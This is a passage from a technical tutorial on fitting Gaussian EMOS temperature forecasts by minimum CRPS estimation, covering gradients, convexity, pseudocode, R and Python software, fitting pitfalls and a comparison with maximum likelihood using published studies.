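The corrected forecast scores better here because it is closer to the observation and wider. If the temperature had been exactly 2.0 °C, the raw Gaussian would have scored better, with a CRPS of 0.19 against 0.46. Because the better forecast can change from night to night, the fit minimises the mean CRPS over many nights.

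### Why the CRPS is a proper score

A score is proper if forecasters get the lowest expected score by issuing the distribution they actually believe. It is strictly proper if no other forecast does equally well. Suppose the temperature really follows a distribution G and the forecaster issues F. At each threshold t, the expected squared gap is

(F(t) − G(t))² + G(t)(1 − G(t))

Integrating over t splits the expected CRPS into two parts. The first is positive unless F and G are the same distribution, in which case it is zero. The second comes from uncertainty in the weather itself and does not depend on the forecast. The CRPS is therefore strictly proper for all distributions with a finite mean, including every Gaussian.

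An improper score can ruin a fit. Gneiting and Raftery discuss a criterion from the statistical literature, (y − μ)² + σ², which adds the squared error to the forecast variance and so penalises both errors and wide forecasts. Because σ appears only in the second term, the criterion is lowest at σ = 0, whatever the data. An EMOS fit based on it would set c and d to zero and issue forecasts with no uncertainty.

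The deduction for width in the CRPS prevents this. If temperatures scatter around μ with a standard deviation of 1.4 °C, a forecast with that σ has an expected score of 0.79. Halving σ raises the score by 8%, and doubling it raises the score by 16%, but a 10% error in σ adds only about 0.25%. Because the score is nearly flat around the best width, a modest set of training data cannot determine c and d precisely.

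If the model is right, propriety also implies that the fitted coefficients approach the true ones as the training data grow. *Evaluating Probabilistic Forecasts with scoringRules* (Jordan, Krüger and Lerch, 2017) illustrates this with 1,000 simulated samples, each with 500 values from a Gaussian with mean −1 and standard deviation 2. Both parameters were estimated from each sample by minimising the mean CRPS, and the estimates clustered around the true values. Real temperatures never follow the model exactly, so the split above implies that the fit approaches the coefficients whose forecast distributions have the smallest average squared distance from the true distributions.

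### The gradient

To improve a set of coefficients, the computer needs to know how the score changes when each of them changes. The first step is to differentiate the score with respect to μ and σ. Write the score as σ g(z), with g(z) standing for the square brackets in the formula above. Because the derivative of φ(z) is −zφ(z), two terms cancel and g′(z) = 2Φ(z) − 1. Since z itself depends on μ and σ, the chain rule then gives

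∂CRPS/∂μ = 1 − 2Φ(z)

∂CRPS/∂σ = 2φ(z) − 1/√π

Φ(z) is the observation's PIT value. The derivative with respect to μ is therefore zero when the observation equals the forecast mean, and it lies between −1 and 1.

The derivative of the CRPS with respect to σ changes sign where z² = ln 2, or 0.83 standard deviations from the forecast mean. Reducing σ slightly lowers the CRPS if the observation is closer than that, and raises it if the observation is further away. When the Gaussian forecasts are calibrated, about 60% of nights fall in the first group and 40% in the second. Their effects balance because the derivative can reach −0.56 for observations far from the mean but never exceeds 0.23 for those near it.

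The second step is to find the derivatives with respect to the coefficients. Since μ = a + b x̄ and σ = c + d s, where x̄ is the ensemble mean, the derivative for b is the derivative for a multiplied by x̄, and the derivative for d is the derivative for c multiplied by s. On the night of −0.5 °C, x̄ was 2.0 and s was 0.8.

| Coefficient | Derivative | Value | Direction that lowers the score |
|---|---|---|---|
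| a | 1 − 2Φ(z) | 0.80 | down |
| b | x̄ (1 − 2Φ(z)) | 1.60 | down |
| c | 2φ(z) − 1/√π | −0.22 | up |
| d | s (2φ(z) − 1/√π) | −0.17 | up |

The night was colder than forecast, so lowering a and b reduces the CRPS. Raising c and d also reduces it, because the observation was 1.29 standard deviations from the centre. Subtracting one tenth of the gradient from the coefficients gives a = −0.68, b = 0.79, c = 1.02 and d = 0.52. The forecast for that night becomes μ = 0.9 °C and σ = 1.4 °C, and the CRPS falls from 1.14 to 0.84. A real fit averages the gradient over all nights in the training data, and close to the minimum the gradients from different nights nearly cancel.

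Whether a forecast error favours a higher or lower b depends on the sign of the ensemble mean x̄. If x̄ is −4 °C, a night colder than forecast favours a higher b, because raising b lowers the forecast mean. The derivative with respect to b also grows in size as x̄ moves away from zero, which matters for the numerical search.

For the other links, only the multipliers for c and d change. With the variance link they are 1/(2σ) and s²/(2σ), and with the log link they are σ and σ log s. If each member has its own weight, the derivative with respect to that weight is the member's forecast times (1 − 2Φ(z)).

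### Convexity

A function is convex if a straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. It can have a flat bottom but not separate valleys of different depths, so if no small change from a point lowers the function's value, no other point has a lower value.

With the standard-deviation link, the mean CRPS is convex in (a, b, c, d) wherever σ is positive on every training night. The expectation form gives a short proof. For a fixed value of Z, the distance from a draw to the observation is

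|a + b x̄ + (c + d s)Z − y|

The difference X − y is linear in the four coefficients, so its absolute value is convex. Averaging over Z keeps it convex, so E|X − y| is convex. The other term, ½E|X − X′|, equals (c + d s)/√π, which is linear, so subtracting it preserves convexity. Averaging over nights does too. The proof also works with a separate weight for each member, since μ is still linear in the weights. Requiring c and d to be non-negative keeps the problem convex, because the allowed region is convex.

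The second derivatives lead to the same conclusion. In the source code of the R package scoringRules, *Calculating scores for the normal distribution*, the matrix of second derivatives for one night with respect to μ and σ is 2φ(z)/σ times

| | μ | σ |
|---|---|---|
| μ | 1 | z |
| σ | z | z² |

For small changes h in μ and k in σ, the curvature is therefore proportional to (h + kz)², which is never negative. It is zero when h = −kz, so a single night leaves one direction flat. Combining nights with different values of z, x̄ and s removes the flat directions and makes the minimum unique.

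The proof fails for the variance link, σ² = c + d s², because σ is no longer linear in c and d. Convexity itself can fail too. If d = 0 and the observation equals μ, the score is 0.23√c, which is concave in c. The log link doesn't guarantee convexity either. A non-convex function can still have a single minimum, and in practice the search may well find the global minimum. But Gneiting and colleagues, who used the variance link, warned that they could not guarantee a global optimum and that the result could depend on the starting values. They found that starting values based on past experience usually gave good solutions. With the variance or log link, a sensible precaution is to repeat the fit from two or three starting points and keep the result with the lowest mean CRPS.

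### Properties of the fitted forecasts

At the minimum, the average derivative for each coefficient is zero, unless a limit on c or d stops the search first. With the standard-deviation link, this gives four conditions on the training data:

- From a, the PIT values average exactly one half.
- From b, the PIT values have no correlation with the ensemble mean, so the forecasts are not systematically too warm on warm days and too cold on cold ones.
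- From c, the values of φ(z) average 1/(2√π), or about 0.282, as they would if z had a standard normal distribution.
- From d, the values of φ(z) have no correlation with the spread, so the forecasts are not systematically too narrow on nights of small spread or too wide on nights of large spread.

The conditions from a and b hold for all three links. The variance and log links give weighted versions of the other two conditions. For example, the variance link gives more weight to nights with a small σ.

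These conditions are useful for checking that the search has reached the minimum, but they are much weaker than calibration. Suppose half the observations fall 0.83 standard deviations above the centre of the forecast and half fall 0.83 below. The PIT values then average one half and φ(z) averages 0.282, yet the PIT histogram consists of two spikes, at 0.2 and 0.8. The conditions also hold only for the nights in the fit, so they are no evidence of how well the forecasts will do on new nights.

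### The procedure step by step

1. **Pair forecasts with observations.** Take one station and one lead time, and match each forecast with the temperature at the moment it was for. A 48-hour forecast that started on 28 June belongs with the observation of 30 June. Gneiting and colleagues used exactly that pair as the latest in their training data for forecasts issued on 30 June, because later forecasts had not yet come due.
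2. **Calculate the ensemble mean and spread.** Some software divides by the number of members when it calculates a standard deviation, and some divides by one fewer. The choice changes the spread by 12% with five members and by 1% with 51. The fit adjusts d to suit either version, so the only requirement is to use the same one for fitting and forecasting.
3. **Centre the ensemble mean.** Subtract its average over the training data. Otherwise a and b depend strongly on each other, and the search takes longer.
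4. **Find starting values.** An ordinary least-squares line through the observations and ensemble means gives a and b. Let *r* be the standard deviation of the scatter around that line. A good start for the spread is to attribute half of *r* to c and half to d, so that σ is right on average. If *r* is 1.6 °C and the spread averages 1.2 °C, this gives c = 0.8 and d = 0.67.
5. **Keep σ positive.** Writing c and d as squares, plus a small constant, ensures this at every step of the search.
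6. **Minimise the mean CRPS.** The usual choice is the BFGS algorithm, which takes its name from Broyden, Fletcher, Goldfarb and Shanno. It compares the gradients at successive points to estimate how the score curves, and uses that estimate to choose the direction and length of the next step.
7. **Check the result** before issuing any forecasts.

The following pseudocode carries out steps 2 to 7. The letters γ and δ stand for the square roots from step 5.

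```
input: x[i,1..m] = members for night i,  y[i] = observation

drop nights with a missing forecast or observation
xbar[i] = mean of x[i,1..m]
s[i]    = standard deviation of x[i,1..m]
centre  = mean of xbar over all nights
u[i]    = xbar[i] - centre

a, b  = least-squares line of y on u
r     = standard deviation of y - (a + b*u)
gamma = sqrt(r / 2)
delta = sqrt(r / (2 * mean(s)))

function score(a, b, gamma, delta):
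    mu    = a + b*u
    sigma = 0.01 + gamma^2 + delta^2 * s
    z     = (y - mu) / sigma
    g_mu  = 1 - 2*Phi(z)
    g_sig = 2*phi(z) - 1/sqrt(pi)
    value = mean(sigma*g_sig - (y - mu)*g_mu)
    gradient = ( mean(g_mu),
                 mean(g_mu * u),
                 2*gamma * mean(g_sig),
                 2*delta * mean(g_sig * s) )
    return value, gradient

a, b, gamma, delta = BFGS(score, start = (a, b, gamma, delta))

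check: BFGS reports convergence
check: mean of Phi(z) is 0.500
check: mean of phi(z) is 0.282, unless gamma is near 0
check: if delta is near 0, mean(g_sig * s) is not negative

c = 0.01 + gamma^2
d = delta^2
a = a - b*centre
```

The line that computes the CRPS reuses the two derivatives, because the Gaussian formula can be written as (y − μ)(2Φ(z) − 1) + σ(2φ(z) − 1/√π). The last line undoes the centring so that the coefficients apply to the ensemble mean in its original units. The forecaster then puts tonight's ensemble mean and spread into the equations for μ and σ.

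The gradient is worth testing before the first real fit. Increasing one coefficient by 0.0001 and dividing the resulting change in the mean score by 0.0001 should give the corresponding entry of the gradient to three or four digits. A sign error in a hand-written gradient usually makes BFGS stop almost immediately, with coefficients close to the starting values.

Flos, François and colleagues (2025), in *COBASE*, follow much the same steps for stations in Austria and the Netherlands. They use the variance link with non-negative coefficients and minimise the CRPS over the previous 30 days with BFGS. The main difference is that they calculate the CRPS from a finite sample of temperatures instead of the closed form, partly so that they can switch to other distributions.

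For a Gaussian, the closed form is faster than estimating the CRPS from a sample, and it avoids a bias. For *m* random draws, the usual sample formula includes the zero distance between each draw and itself. This makes the deduction for width too small by a factor of 1 − 1/*m*, which favours narrow forecasts. The σ that minimises the expected score is about 11% too small with 17 draws and about 4% too small with 51. Evenly spaced quantiles avoid the noise of random draws but still give only an approximation.

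### Software

The R package *scoringRules* (Jordan, Krueger and colleagues, 2024, version 1.1.3) computes the CRPS of a Gaussian forecast with `crps_norm`, its gradient with `gradcrps_norm` and its second derivatives with `hesscrps_norm`. These functions do little input checking so that they run quickly inside R's general optimiser, `optim`. The forecaster supplies the equations for μ and σ and applies the chain rule to get derivatives with respect to the coefficients.

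Rasp and Lerch (2018), in *Neural networks for post-processing ensemble weather forecasts*, used this package to fit EMOS with the standard-deviation link to two-day ECMWF forecasts at 537 German stations. They fitted the coefficients once, on a fixed set of past forecasts, and found that refitting them every day made no substantial difference to performance.

The R package crch does the whole fit in one command. Zeileis, Messner and Stauffer (2025), in *Censored Regression with Conditional Heteroscedasticity*, describe version 1.2-2, which uses BFGS with up to 5,000 iterations and reports whether the search converged. For the standard-deviation link, the command is

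```
crch(obs ~ ensmean | enssd, data = train,
     link.scale = "identity", type = "crps")
```

The variables before the vertical bar determine μ, and those after it determine σ. Both options at the end of the command are needed because the defaults are maximum likelihood and a logarithmic scale for σ. Without `link.scale = "identity"`, the command would fit log σ = c + d s. This also differs from the log link, which needs `log(enssd)` after the bar. The variance link uses `link.scale = "quadratic"` with the variable `I(enssd^2)`. The default search sets no limits on c and d, but the manual lists upper and lower bounds for a related algorithm, L-BFGS-B.

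The Python package scoringrules has a function, `crps_normal`, that a general optimiser such as SciPy's `minimize` can use. The formula in its online documentation omits the 2 in front of Φ, but the code gives the right answer. In the documentation's example, an observation of 0, a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.4 give 0.1034. The printed formula would give 0.1435, so the example is a good test for anyone writing the score from scratch.

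Machine-learning libraries can also minimise the CRPS. Rasp and Lerch trained their networks on it with Adam, a form of stochastic gradient descent, which updates the coefficients after each batch of forecasts instead of after the whole training set. Their simplest network has no hidden layer and six coefficients, two more than EMOS, because the ensemble mean and spread each affect both μ and σ. Adam suits large networks and millions of forecasts, but BFGS is simpler for fitting four coefficients at one station because it has no batch size or learning rate to choose.

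### When the fit goes wrong

The most damaging failure is a negative σ, which can occur on nights of small spread if nothing keeps c and d non-negative. In scoringRules, the gradient function returns "not a number" if σ is zero or negative, and the version of the score with full input checks stops with an error. Hand-written code may give no warning. In the closed form, changing σ to −σ changes only the sign of the score, so a negative σ gives a negative score. The search can then lower the mean CRPS without limit by making σ ever more negative. A true CRPS is never below zero, so any negative value is a sign of this fault.

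Many programs have an option to ignore invalid values when calculating an average, but using it here makes the problem worse. Nights with a negative σ drop out of the mean score, so the search can improve the score by making its worst nights invalid. It is safer to count the valid nights at the end and confirm that none are missing.

A fitted d of zero may mean that spread and error are unrelated, but the search can also get stuck there. If d is written as δ², the derivative of the CRPS with respect to δ is 2δ times the derivative with respect to d. This is zero at δ = 0 even if a larger d would improve the score, so a search that starts at δ = 0 never leaves it. Writing d as an exponential causes a similar problem, because the derivative shrinks towards zero as d does. The derivative with respect to d distinguishes the two cases. If it is positive or zero, d = 0 is the right answer, and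 if it is clearly negative, the fit needs to be restarted from a larger d.

The coefficients c and d are also hard to estimate separately when the spread hardly varies in the training data. Suppose it stays between 1.1 and 1.3 °C. Then c = 1.0 and d = 0.5 give a σ of 1.55 to 1.65 °C, while c = 0.4 and d = 1.0 give 1.5 to 1.7 °C. If the first pair is right, using the second raises the expected CRPS by less than 0.03%, too little for the training data to show which is right. The choice would matter on an unusual night with a spread of 3 °C, when the first pair gives a σ of 2.5 °C and the second 3.4 °C. With μ at 1.3 °C, the chance of frost would be 30% using the first pair and 35% using the second.

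When the ensemble spread s varies little in the training data, c and d typically swing in opposite directions from one fit to the next while the mean CRPS stays nearly the same. Convexity doesn't prevent this, because the score has a long, nearly flat valley instead of a clear minimum. Centring the spread, as in σ = c′ + d(s − average s), makes the search easier and leaves c′ well determined, but d is as uncertain as before. The forecaster can set d to zero or use training data with a wider range of spreads.

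Mixed units can pass unnoticed because the intercept a adjusts for the difference. Weather models usually store temperatures in kelvin, and stations often report degrees Celsius. If the valley station's forecasts were in kelvin, the fit would give the same μ, with b still at 0.95 but a at about −260 instead of −0.6. Without centring, though, the search would be harder, because the derivative for b would be roughly 275 times that for a. Pairing forecasts with the wrong day's observations does make the fitted forecasts worse. It usually gives a slope b well below 1 and a large σ, because yesterday's forecast is a poor guide to today's temperature.

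The observations need checking before the fit. In most software, a single missing value makes the mean score invalid, and Rasp and Lerch left such cases out. Codes for missing data are more dangerous if the program reads them as temperatures. One value of −999 among 40 nights would lower the starting value of a by about 25 °C and raise the mean CRPS by a similar amount. The CRPS limits how much any one night can affect the coefficients, so the final fit might look plausible despite the poor start. A broken sensor that repeats the same reading for days is harder to spot, since each value may be reasonable by itself.

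A list of the nights with the largest standardised errors will reveal most of these faults. The forecaster should compare those readings with neighbouring stations before deleting anything, because a very cold night in a valley can be a real inversion, and accurate frost forecasts matter most on those nights.

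## Minimum CRPS compared with maximum likelihood

Maximum likelihood is the standard alternative to minimum CRPS estimation, and Jewson and colleagues used it for the first version of EMOS. If temperature errors follow the assumed Gaussian, the two methods give nearly the same coefficients. If large errors are more common than under a Gaussian, maximum likelihood gives wider forecasts than minimum CRPS does. A Gaussian then fits poorly with either method, so the choice of distribution matters more than the choice of method.

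### The logarithmic score

The likelihood of a set of coefficients is the product, over all nights in the training data, of the density that each forecast gave to the observed temperature. Maximum likelihood chooses the coefficients with the largest product. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. Changing its sign and dividing by the number of nights then gives the mean logarithmic score, so maximising the likelihood is the same as minimising that score. For a Gaussian forecast with standardised error z = (y − μ)/σ,

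logarithmic score = log σ + z²/2 + ½ log(2π)

The first term penalises wide forecasts and the second penalises errors that are large relative to σ. The score is strictly proper, like the CRPS, but it depends only on the forecast density at the observation. On the night when the valley station recorded −0.5 °C, the score is 2.08 for the corrected forecast and 5.58 for the Gaussian with the raw mean and spread. The difference of 3.5 means that the corrected forecast's density at the observation was 33 times as high.

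If σ is the same every night, maximum likelihood reproduces the ordinary regression that forecasters used before EMOS.

### How each score treats a large error

Gneiting and colleagues preferred the CRPS because it grows linearly with a large error, whereas the logarithmic score grows quadratically. The derivatives of the logarithmic score, −z/σ with respect to μ and (1 − z²)/σ with respect to σ, are unbounded, while the corresponding CRPS derivatives never exceed 1 and 0.56 in absolute value. The table shows the effect of increasingly cold observations on the corrected valley forecast, with μ = 1.3 °C and σ = 1.4 °C.

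| Observed (°C) | Error in units of σ | CRPS | Logarithmic score | CRPS derivative for σ | Logarithmic derivative for σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 0 | 0.33 | 1.26 | 0.23 | 0.71 |
| −0.1 | 1 | 0.84 | 1.76 | −0.08 | 0 |
| −1.5 | 2 | 2.03 | 3.26 | −0.46 | −2.14 |
| −2.9 | 3 | 3.41 | 5.76 | −0.56 | −5.71 |
| −5.7 | 5 | 6.21 | 13.76 | −0.56 | −17.14 |

The two scores have different units, so values can be compared only within a column. With the logarithmic score, a night when the temperature is five standard deviations from the forecast mean pushes σ upwards eight times as strongly as a night when it is two standard deviations away. With the CRPS, the ratio is only 1.2.

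Suppose a forecaster fits a constant μ and σ to 40 nights. On 39 of them the errors follow a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1.4 °C, and on the remaining night the temperature is 7 °C below the forecast. Maximum likelihood raises σ to about 1.76 °C, and minimum CRPS raises it to about 1.48 °C. If that night's value is instead a missing-data code of −999, maximum likelihood gives a σ of about 156 °C, but minimum CRPS still gives 1.48 °C.

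Dawid, Musio and Ventura (2014), in *Minimum Scoring Rule Inference*, call an estimator B-robust if a small contamination of the data has a limited effect on it, wherever the bad values lie. A bounded gradient guarantees this, so minimum CRPS estimates of a constant μ and σ are B-robust, unlike maximum likelihood estimates for a Gaussian. In simulations, they drew samples of 30 values from a standard Gaussian but replaced about 5% of the values with draws from a Gaussian ten times as wide. Likelihood-based regions that should have contained the true mean and standard deviation 95% of the time did so 36% of the time. Regions based on a different robust score, the Tsallis score, did so more than 90% of the time.

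Minimum CRPS fitting gives only limited protection against large errors. *Local scale invariance and robustness of proper scoring rules* (2019) measures robustness by how fast the score grows with the error. By that measure, the CRPS for a Gaussian is less sensitive than the logarithmic score but still not robust. A corrupted forecast file can also distort a minimum CRPS fit badly, because the gradients for b and d grow with the ensemble mean and spread.

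### The price when the errors are Gaussian

The robustness of minimum CRPS makes its estimate of σ less precise if the Gaussian is right, because large errors then contain real information about σ. We can calculate this loss of precision exactly with a theorem that Dawid and colleagues set out for proper scores. With *n* independent nights and a single unknown parameter, the variance of the estimate approaches J/(nK²) as *n* grows, where J is the average squared gradient of the score and K is its average second derivative. For a Gaussian with constant μ and σ, the errors are symmetric, so the estimates of μ and σ are uncorrelated and we can treat them one at a time.

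For the mean, the gradient is 1 − 2Φ(z). If the model is right, Φ(z) is uniform between 0 and 1, so the gradient is uniform between −1 and 1 and J = 1/3. The second derivative is 2φ(z)/σ, which averages K = 1/(σ√π). The variance is therefore

(1/3) × πσ²/n = 1.047 σ²/n

The maximum likelihood estimate has a variance of σ²/n, the lowest possible for large samples. The efficiency of minimum CRPS, which is this variance divided by that of the minimum CRPS estimate, is 3/π, or about 95%.

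For the standard deviation, the gradient is 2φ(z) − 1/√π. The average of φ(z)² is 1/(2π√3), which gives J = (2/√3 − 1)/π. The second derivative is 2z²φ(z)/σ, which averages K = 1/(2σ√π). The variance is

(8/√3 − 4) σ²/n = 0.619 σ²/n

compared with 0.5 σ²/n for maximum likelihood, so the efficiency is about 81%. Minimum CRPS needs about 50 nights to estimate σ as precisely as maximum likelihood does from 40. The same percentages apply to a and b, and to c and d, if the true σ is the same every night. They are somewhat lower if it varies.

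Jordan and colleagues compared the two methods on simulated samples of 500 Gaussian values. The estimates of the mean varied by very similar amounts, and those of σ varied slightly less with maximum likelihood.

Choosing minimum CRPS over maximum likelihood hardly affects the forecasts, because the expected CRPS is nearly flat around the best μ and σ. Estimating both parameters from 40 nights raises the expected CRPS on new nights by about 1.6% with maximum likelihood and 1.7% with minimum CRPS. Minimum CRPS is therefore slightly worse even when judged by CRPS, but only by about 0.1%, and it protects against bad readings.

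### The comparison from 2005

Gneiting and colleagues tested both methods on two-day forecasts for the Pacific Northwest, refitting each day to the latest 40 days of data. They checked the central 66.7% prediction interval because the range of a five-member ensemble should contain that share of observations.

| | Temperature, likelihood | Temperature, CRPS | Pressure, likelihood | Pressure, CRPS |
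|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean CRPS | 1.615 | 1.606 | 1.394 | 1.393 |
| Mean logarithmic score | 2.490 | 2.487 | 2.327 | 2.326 |
| Coverage of 66.7% interval | 72.7% | 68.6% | 68.1% | 65.9% |
| Average width (°C or millibars) | 5.92 | 5.43 | 4.92 | 4.71 |

They concluded that minimum CRPS "clearly performed better", with sharper and better calibrated forecasts. They added that maximum likelihood tends to make forecasts too wide.

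The scores alone do not support such a strong conclusion. The CRPS differed by 0.6% for temperature and by less than 0.1% for pressure, over only 39 test days. The temperature intervals are better evidence. With maximum likelihood, their coverage was six percentage points too high. With minimum CRPS, it was only two points too high, and the intervals were 8% narrower. Minimum CRPS also had the lower logarithmic score on new days, even though maximum likelihood minimises that score in training.

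We would expect this pattern if large temperature errors were more common than in a Gaussian distribution. Using one set of coefficients for the whole region each day may have contributed. Mixing stations with small and large typical errors produces heavy tails, meaning more very large errors than in a Gaussian with the same overall standard deviation, even if the errors at each station are Gaussian.

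### A larger test in central Europe

Gebetsberger, Messner and colleagues (2018), in *Estimation Methods for Nonhomogeneous Regression Models*, investigated why the two methods disagree in practice when they should agree in theory. They used 50-member ECMWF forecasts for 11 stations in Austria, Italy, Switzerland and Germany from 2011 to 2016, with lead times from 6 to 96 hours in three-hour steps. They fitted a separate regression for each station and lead time, leaving out those for which two stations lacked night-time observations, for a total of 311. The model used the log link for σ and added a yearly cycle to the equation for μ. They divided the data at random into ten parts and forecast each part with coefficients fitted to the other nine, which produced 581,076 forecasts to check.

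At a valley station in the Alps, minimum CRPS gave narrower 90% intervals than maximum likelihood at every lead time. At some lead times, however, its intervals contained too few observations, while the maximum likelihood intervals contained too many. For 24-hour forecasts, the maximum likelihood PIT histogram had a hump in the middle, which indicates that the forecasts were too wide. The minimum CRPS histogram had a smaller hump but extra peaks near both ends, because the forecasts were still a little too wide for ordinary nights and were too narrow for extreme ones.

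They then replaced the Gaussian with two distributions with heavier tails. The logistic distribution has a fixed shape and makes errors beyond three standard deviations about three times as common as in a Gaussian. Student's t distribution has an extra parameter, the degrees of freedom ν, that controls the tails. A small ν gives heavy tails, and the distribution approaches a Gaussian as ν increases. With Student's t, the two estimation methods gave almost the same forecasts at the Alpine station, and the 24-hour PIT histograms were nearly flat.

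The heavier tails helped at most of the other stations too. The table shows how often each distribution beat a Gaussian fitted by the same method, across all 311 regressions.

| Distribution | Fitted by | Lower CRPS | Lower logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | CRPS | 59% | 84% |
| Logistic | Likelihood | 76% | 82% |
| Student's t | CRPS | 80% | 93% |
| Student's t | Likelihood | 86% | 97% |

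The logarithmic score improved more often than the CRPS, as expected from its greater sensitivity to the tails. Student's t had the best average on both scores, but its advantage over the logistic was small, perhaps because their fitted tails were similar. The median ν was about 9 with maximum likelihood and 11 with minimum CRPS, and a t distribution with ν = 9 has the same kurtosis (a standard measure of tail weight) as the logistic. The extra flexibility of Student's t did not always help, since in 18-hour forecasts for all the stations together its tails were too heavy, while the logistic was almost perfectly calibrated.

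### The simulation with known coefficients

It is impossible to tell from real data which method gets closer to the true coefficients, so Gebetsberger and colleagues also created artificial data that resembled the Alpine station. They drew 5,000 pairs of ensemble mean and spread, used known equations to set the location and scale of a logistic distribution for each pair, and drew an observation from it. They repeated this 1,000 times.

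With a Gaussian fit, the median estimates over the repetitions recovered the two coefficients for μ and the slope for the spread under both methods. Extreme observations had more influence on maximum likelihood, so it gave a larger offset for the spread than minimum CRPS did. The hump and W shapes from the Alpine station appeared again and became clearer as the data grew to 50,000 cases, so more data would not have fixed the problem.

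With a logistic distribution, both methods recovered all the coefficients and produced flat PIT histograms. Maximum likelihood was slightly more precise, in line with the efficiency calculation. In a reversed experiment, a logistic model fitted to Gaussian observations gave an M-shaped histogram, which indicates that its tails were too heavy. The two methods again differed most in the tails.

They concluded that neither method is better in general. With a suitable distribution, both produce similar forecasts, as expected if each approaches the true coefficients given enough data. A clear difference therefore indicates that the model is wrong, and in these data the most likely fault was the tail of the Gaussian.

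### Testing the 2005 claim

A short calculation reconciles the two studies. Suppose the errors follow a logistic distribution and a forecaster fits a Gaussian with constant μ and σ to a very large sample. Maximum likelihood sets σ equal to the standard deviation of the errors. Minimum CRPS makes σ about 6% smaller, close to the 8% difference in width that Gneiting and colleagues found. The fitted intervals contain the following shares of observations.

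| Nominal coverage | Likelihood | CRPS |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 54.5% | 51.8% |
| 66.7% | 70.5% | 67.6% |
| 90% | 90.4% | 88.5% |
| 99% | 98.1% | 97.5% |

Minimum CRPS is better calibrated at 66.7%, the level Gneiting and colleagues checked, but maximum likelihood is better at 90% and 99%. The 2005 results are therefore good evidence that minimum CRPS gives better forecasts of ordinary temperatures when a Gaussian is slightly wrong, but they do not show that it is better calibrated overall. A grower worried about temperatures that occur one night in a hundred would have reason to prefer the likelihood fit, although both fits understate that risk.

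Comparing the two estimates of σ can also serve as a check on the model, but only with enough data. Even when the errors are Gaussian, the estimates differ by chance. Over n nights, their difference has a standard deviation of about 0.34σ/√n, which is 5% of σ for 40 nights and 0.8% for 2,000 nights, or five to six years. A 6% gap could easily be noise in the smaller sample but would be strong evidence of a fault in the model in the larger one.

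Such a gap can come from a poor equation for σ as well as from the wrong choice of distribution. If σ is larger in winter than in summer and the model ignores this, the pooled errors will have heavy tails even if the errors in each season are Gaussian. The regressions in central Europe allowed a yearly cycle in μ but not in σ, so part of the gain from heavy-tailed distributions may have come from this omission. Improving the equation for σ is therefore worth trying before changing the distribution.

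### When heavier tails matter

Changing the distribution makes little difference to the probability of common events. If the valley forecast keeps its mean of 1.3 °C and standard deviation of 1.4 °C but becomes logistic, the chance of frost falls from 18% to 16%. But the chance of a temperature below −5 °C rises from about 1 in 300,000 to 1 in 3,500.

Average scores mostly reflect common events, which helps explain why many forecasters still use the Gaussian. Jobst, Möller and Groß (2024), in *Time Series based Ensemble Model Output Statistics for Temperature Forecasts Postprocessing*, kept it for 283 German stations, reasoning that other distributions differ only slightly. They fitted EMOS by minimum CRPS because they regarded it as more robust. Jordan and colleagues also found only small differences in CRPS between Gaussian, logistic and Student's t models for rainfall at Innsbruck, though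 the two heavy-tailed models did slightly better.

A heavy-tailed distribution also removes much of the original objection to maximum likelihood, because most of the sensitivity to large errors that Gneiting and colleagues criticised comes from combining the logarithmic score with a Gaussian. With a logistic distribution, the logarithmic score grows linearly for large errors, as the CRPS does. With Student's t, it grows only logarithmically.

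For distributions other than the Gaussian, the choice of method can depend on computation. Maximum likelihood requires only a formula for the density, but fast minimum CRPS estimation requires a closed form for the score. *Combining predictive distributions for statistical post-processing of ensemble forecasts* (2016) reports that no closed form is available for its mixture models. *Comparison of nonhomogeneous regression models for probabilistic wind speed forecasting* (2013) also found maximum likelihood more numerically stable for a generalised extreme value distribution. Closed forms exist for the Gaussian, logistic and Student's t. For a Gaussian with the standard-deviation link, minimum CRPS also has the advantage of being a convex problem, unlike maximum likelihood.

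The two scores also weight nights differently. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, note that the CRPS gives more weight to observations from more dispersed distributions. A 10% error in σ worsens the expected CRPS twice as much at a station where σ is 3 °C as at one where it is 1.5 °C, but it worsens the expected logarithmic score equally at both. A minimum CRPS fit to pooled stations will therefore follow the least predictable stations most closely.

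### Training for extremes

Neither standard score concentrates on rare events. Giving the score a larger weight on nights when the event occurred would add that emphasis, but would make the score improper. For example, if the true chance of frost is 18% and frost nights count ten times as much as others, the forecast that minimises the weighted score gives frost a probability of 69%.

Wessel, Ferro and colleagues (2024), in *Improving probabilistic forecasts of extreme wind speeds by training statistical post-processing models*, showed this problem in EMOS forecasts of wind at 124 British stations. Weighting by the observed wind speed appeared to improve CRPS by 26% when they scored only cases of extreme wind. Over all cases, however, the model predicted extreme winds far too often, and its probabilities of exceeding the threshold scored 18% worse.

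The threshold-weighted CRPS integrates the squared difference between the forecast and observed cumulative distribution functions only above a chosen wind speed, and it remains proper. For frost, the integral would cover temperatures below a threshold instead. Training on this score rather than the ordinary CRPS improved the weighted score on new data by about 0.8% for a threshold at the 80th percentile and 1.3% at the 90th. Maximum likelihood did worse than minimum CRPS on both the weighted and unweighted scores.

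The gains came with worse forecasts of ordinary wind speeds. With one of the two distributions and the higher threshold, the unweighted CRPS became 3.6% worse. Minimizing the unweighted CRPS plus 20 times the weighted score kept nearly all the benefit and reduced the loss to 1.6%. The method also needed data from many stations, and the weighted score helped little when the models were trained on single stations.

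In *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models*, Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues (2025) trained three-day wind forecasts with a penalty added to the training score for poor calibration above 12.5 metres per second, a speed that about 2.5% of observations exceeded. The penalty improved their measure of tail miscalibration by 65%, but worsened the measure for the whole distribution by 187% and the CRPS by 4.8%. Adding a weighted CRPS instead improved tail calibration by 45% and worsened the CRPS by only 0.1%. More flexible neural-network models did not fix poor tail calibration unless the training score was also changed. Wind errors differ from temperature errors, so the size of any benefit for forecasts of frost or heat remains uncertain.

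### Which method to use

For a Gaussian fitted to a few weeks of data, minimum CRPS is a better default than maximum likelihood. It is almost as accurate if the Gaussian is right, and one bad reading cannot ruin the fit. Minimum CRPS also suits a longer record if users mainly need probabilities for ordinary temperatures.

With several years of data, the forecaster should fit the Gaussian by both minimum CRPS and maximum likelihood and compare the resulting values of σ. If they agree to within one or two per cent, either set of coefficients will do, though maximum likelihood is slightly more precise. If they differ by more, the next steps are to look for bad observations, allow σ to vary with the season, and then try a logistic or Student's t distribution.

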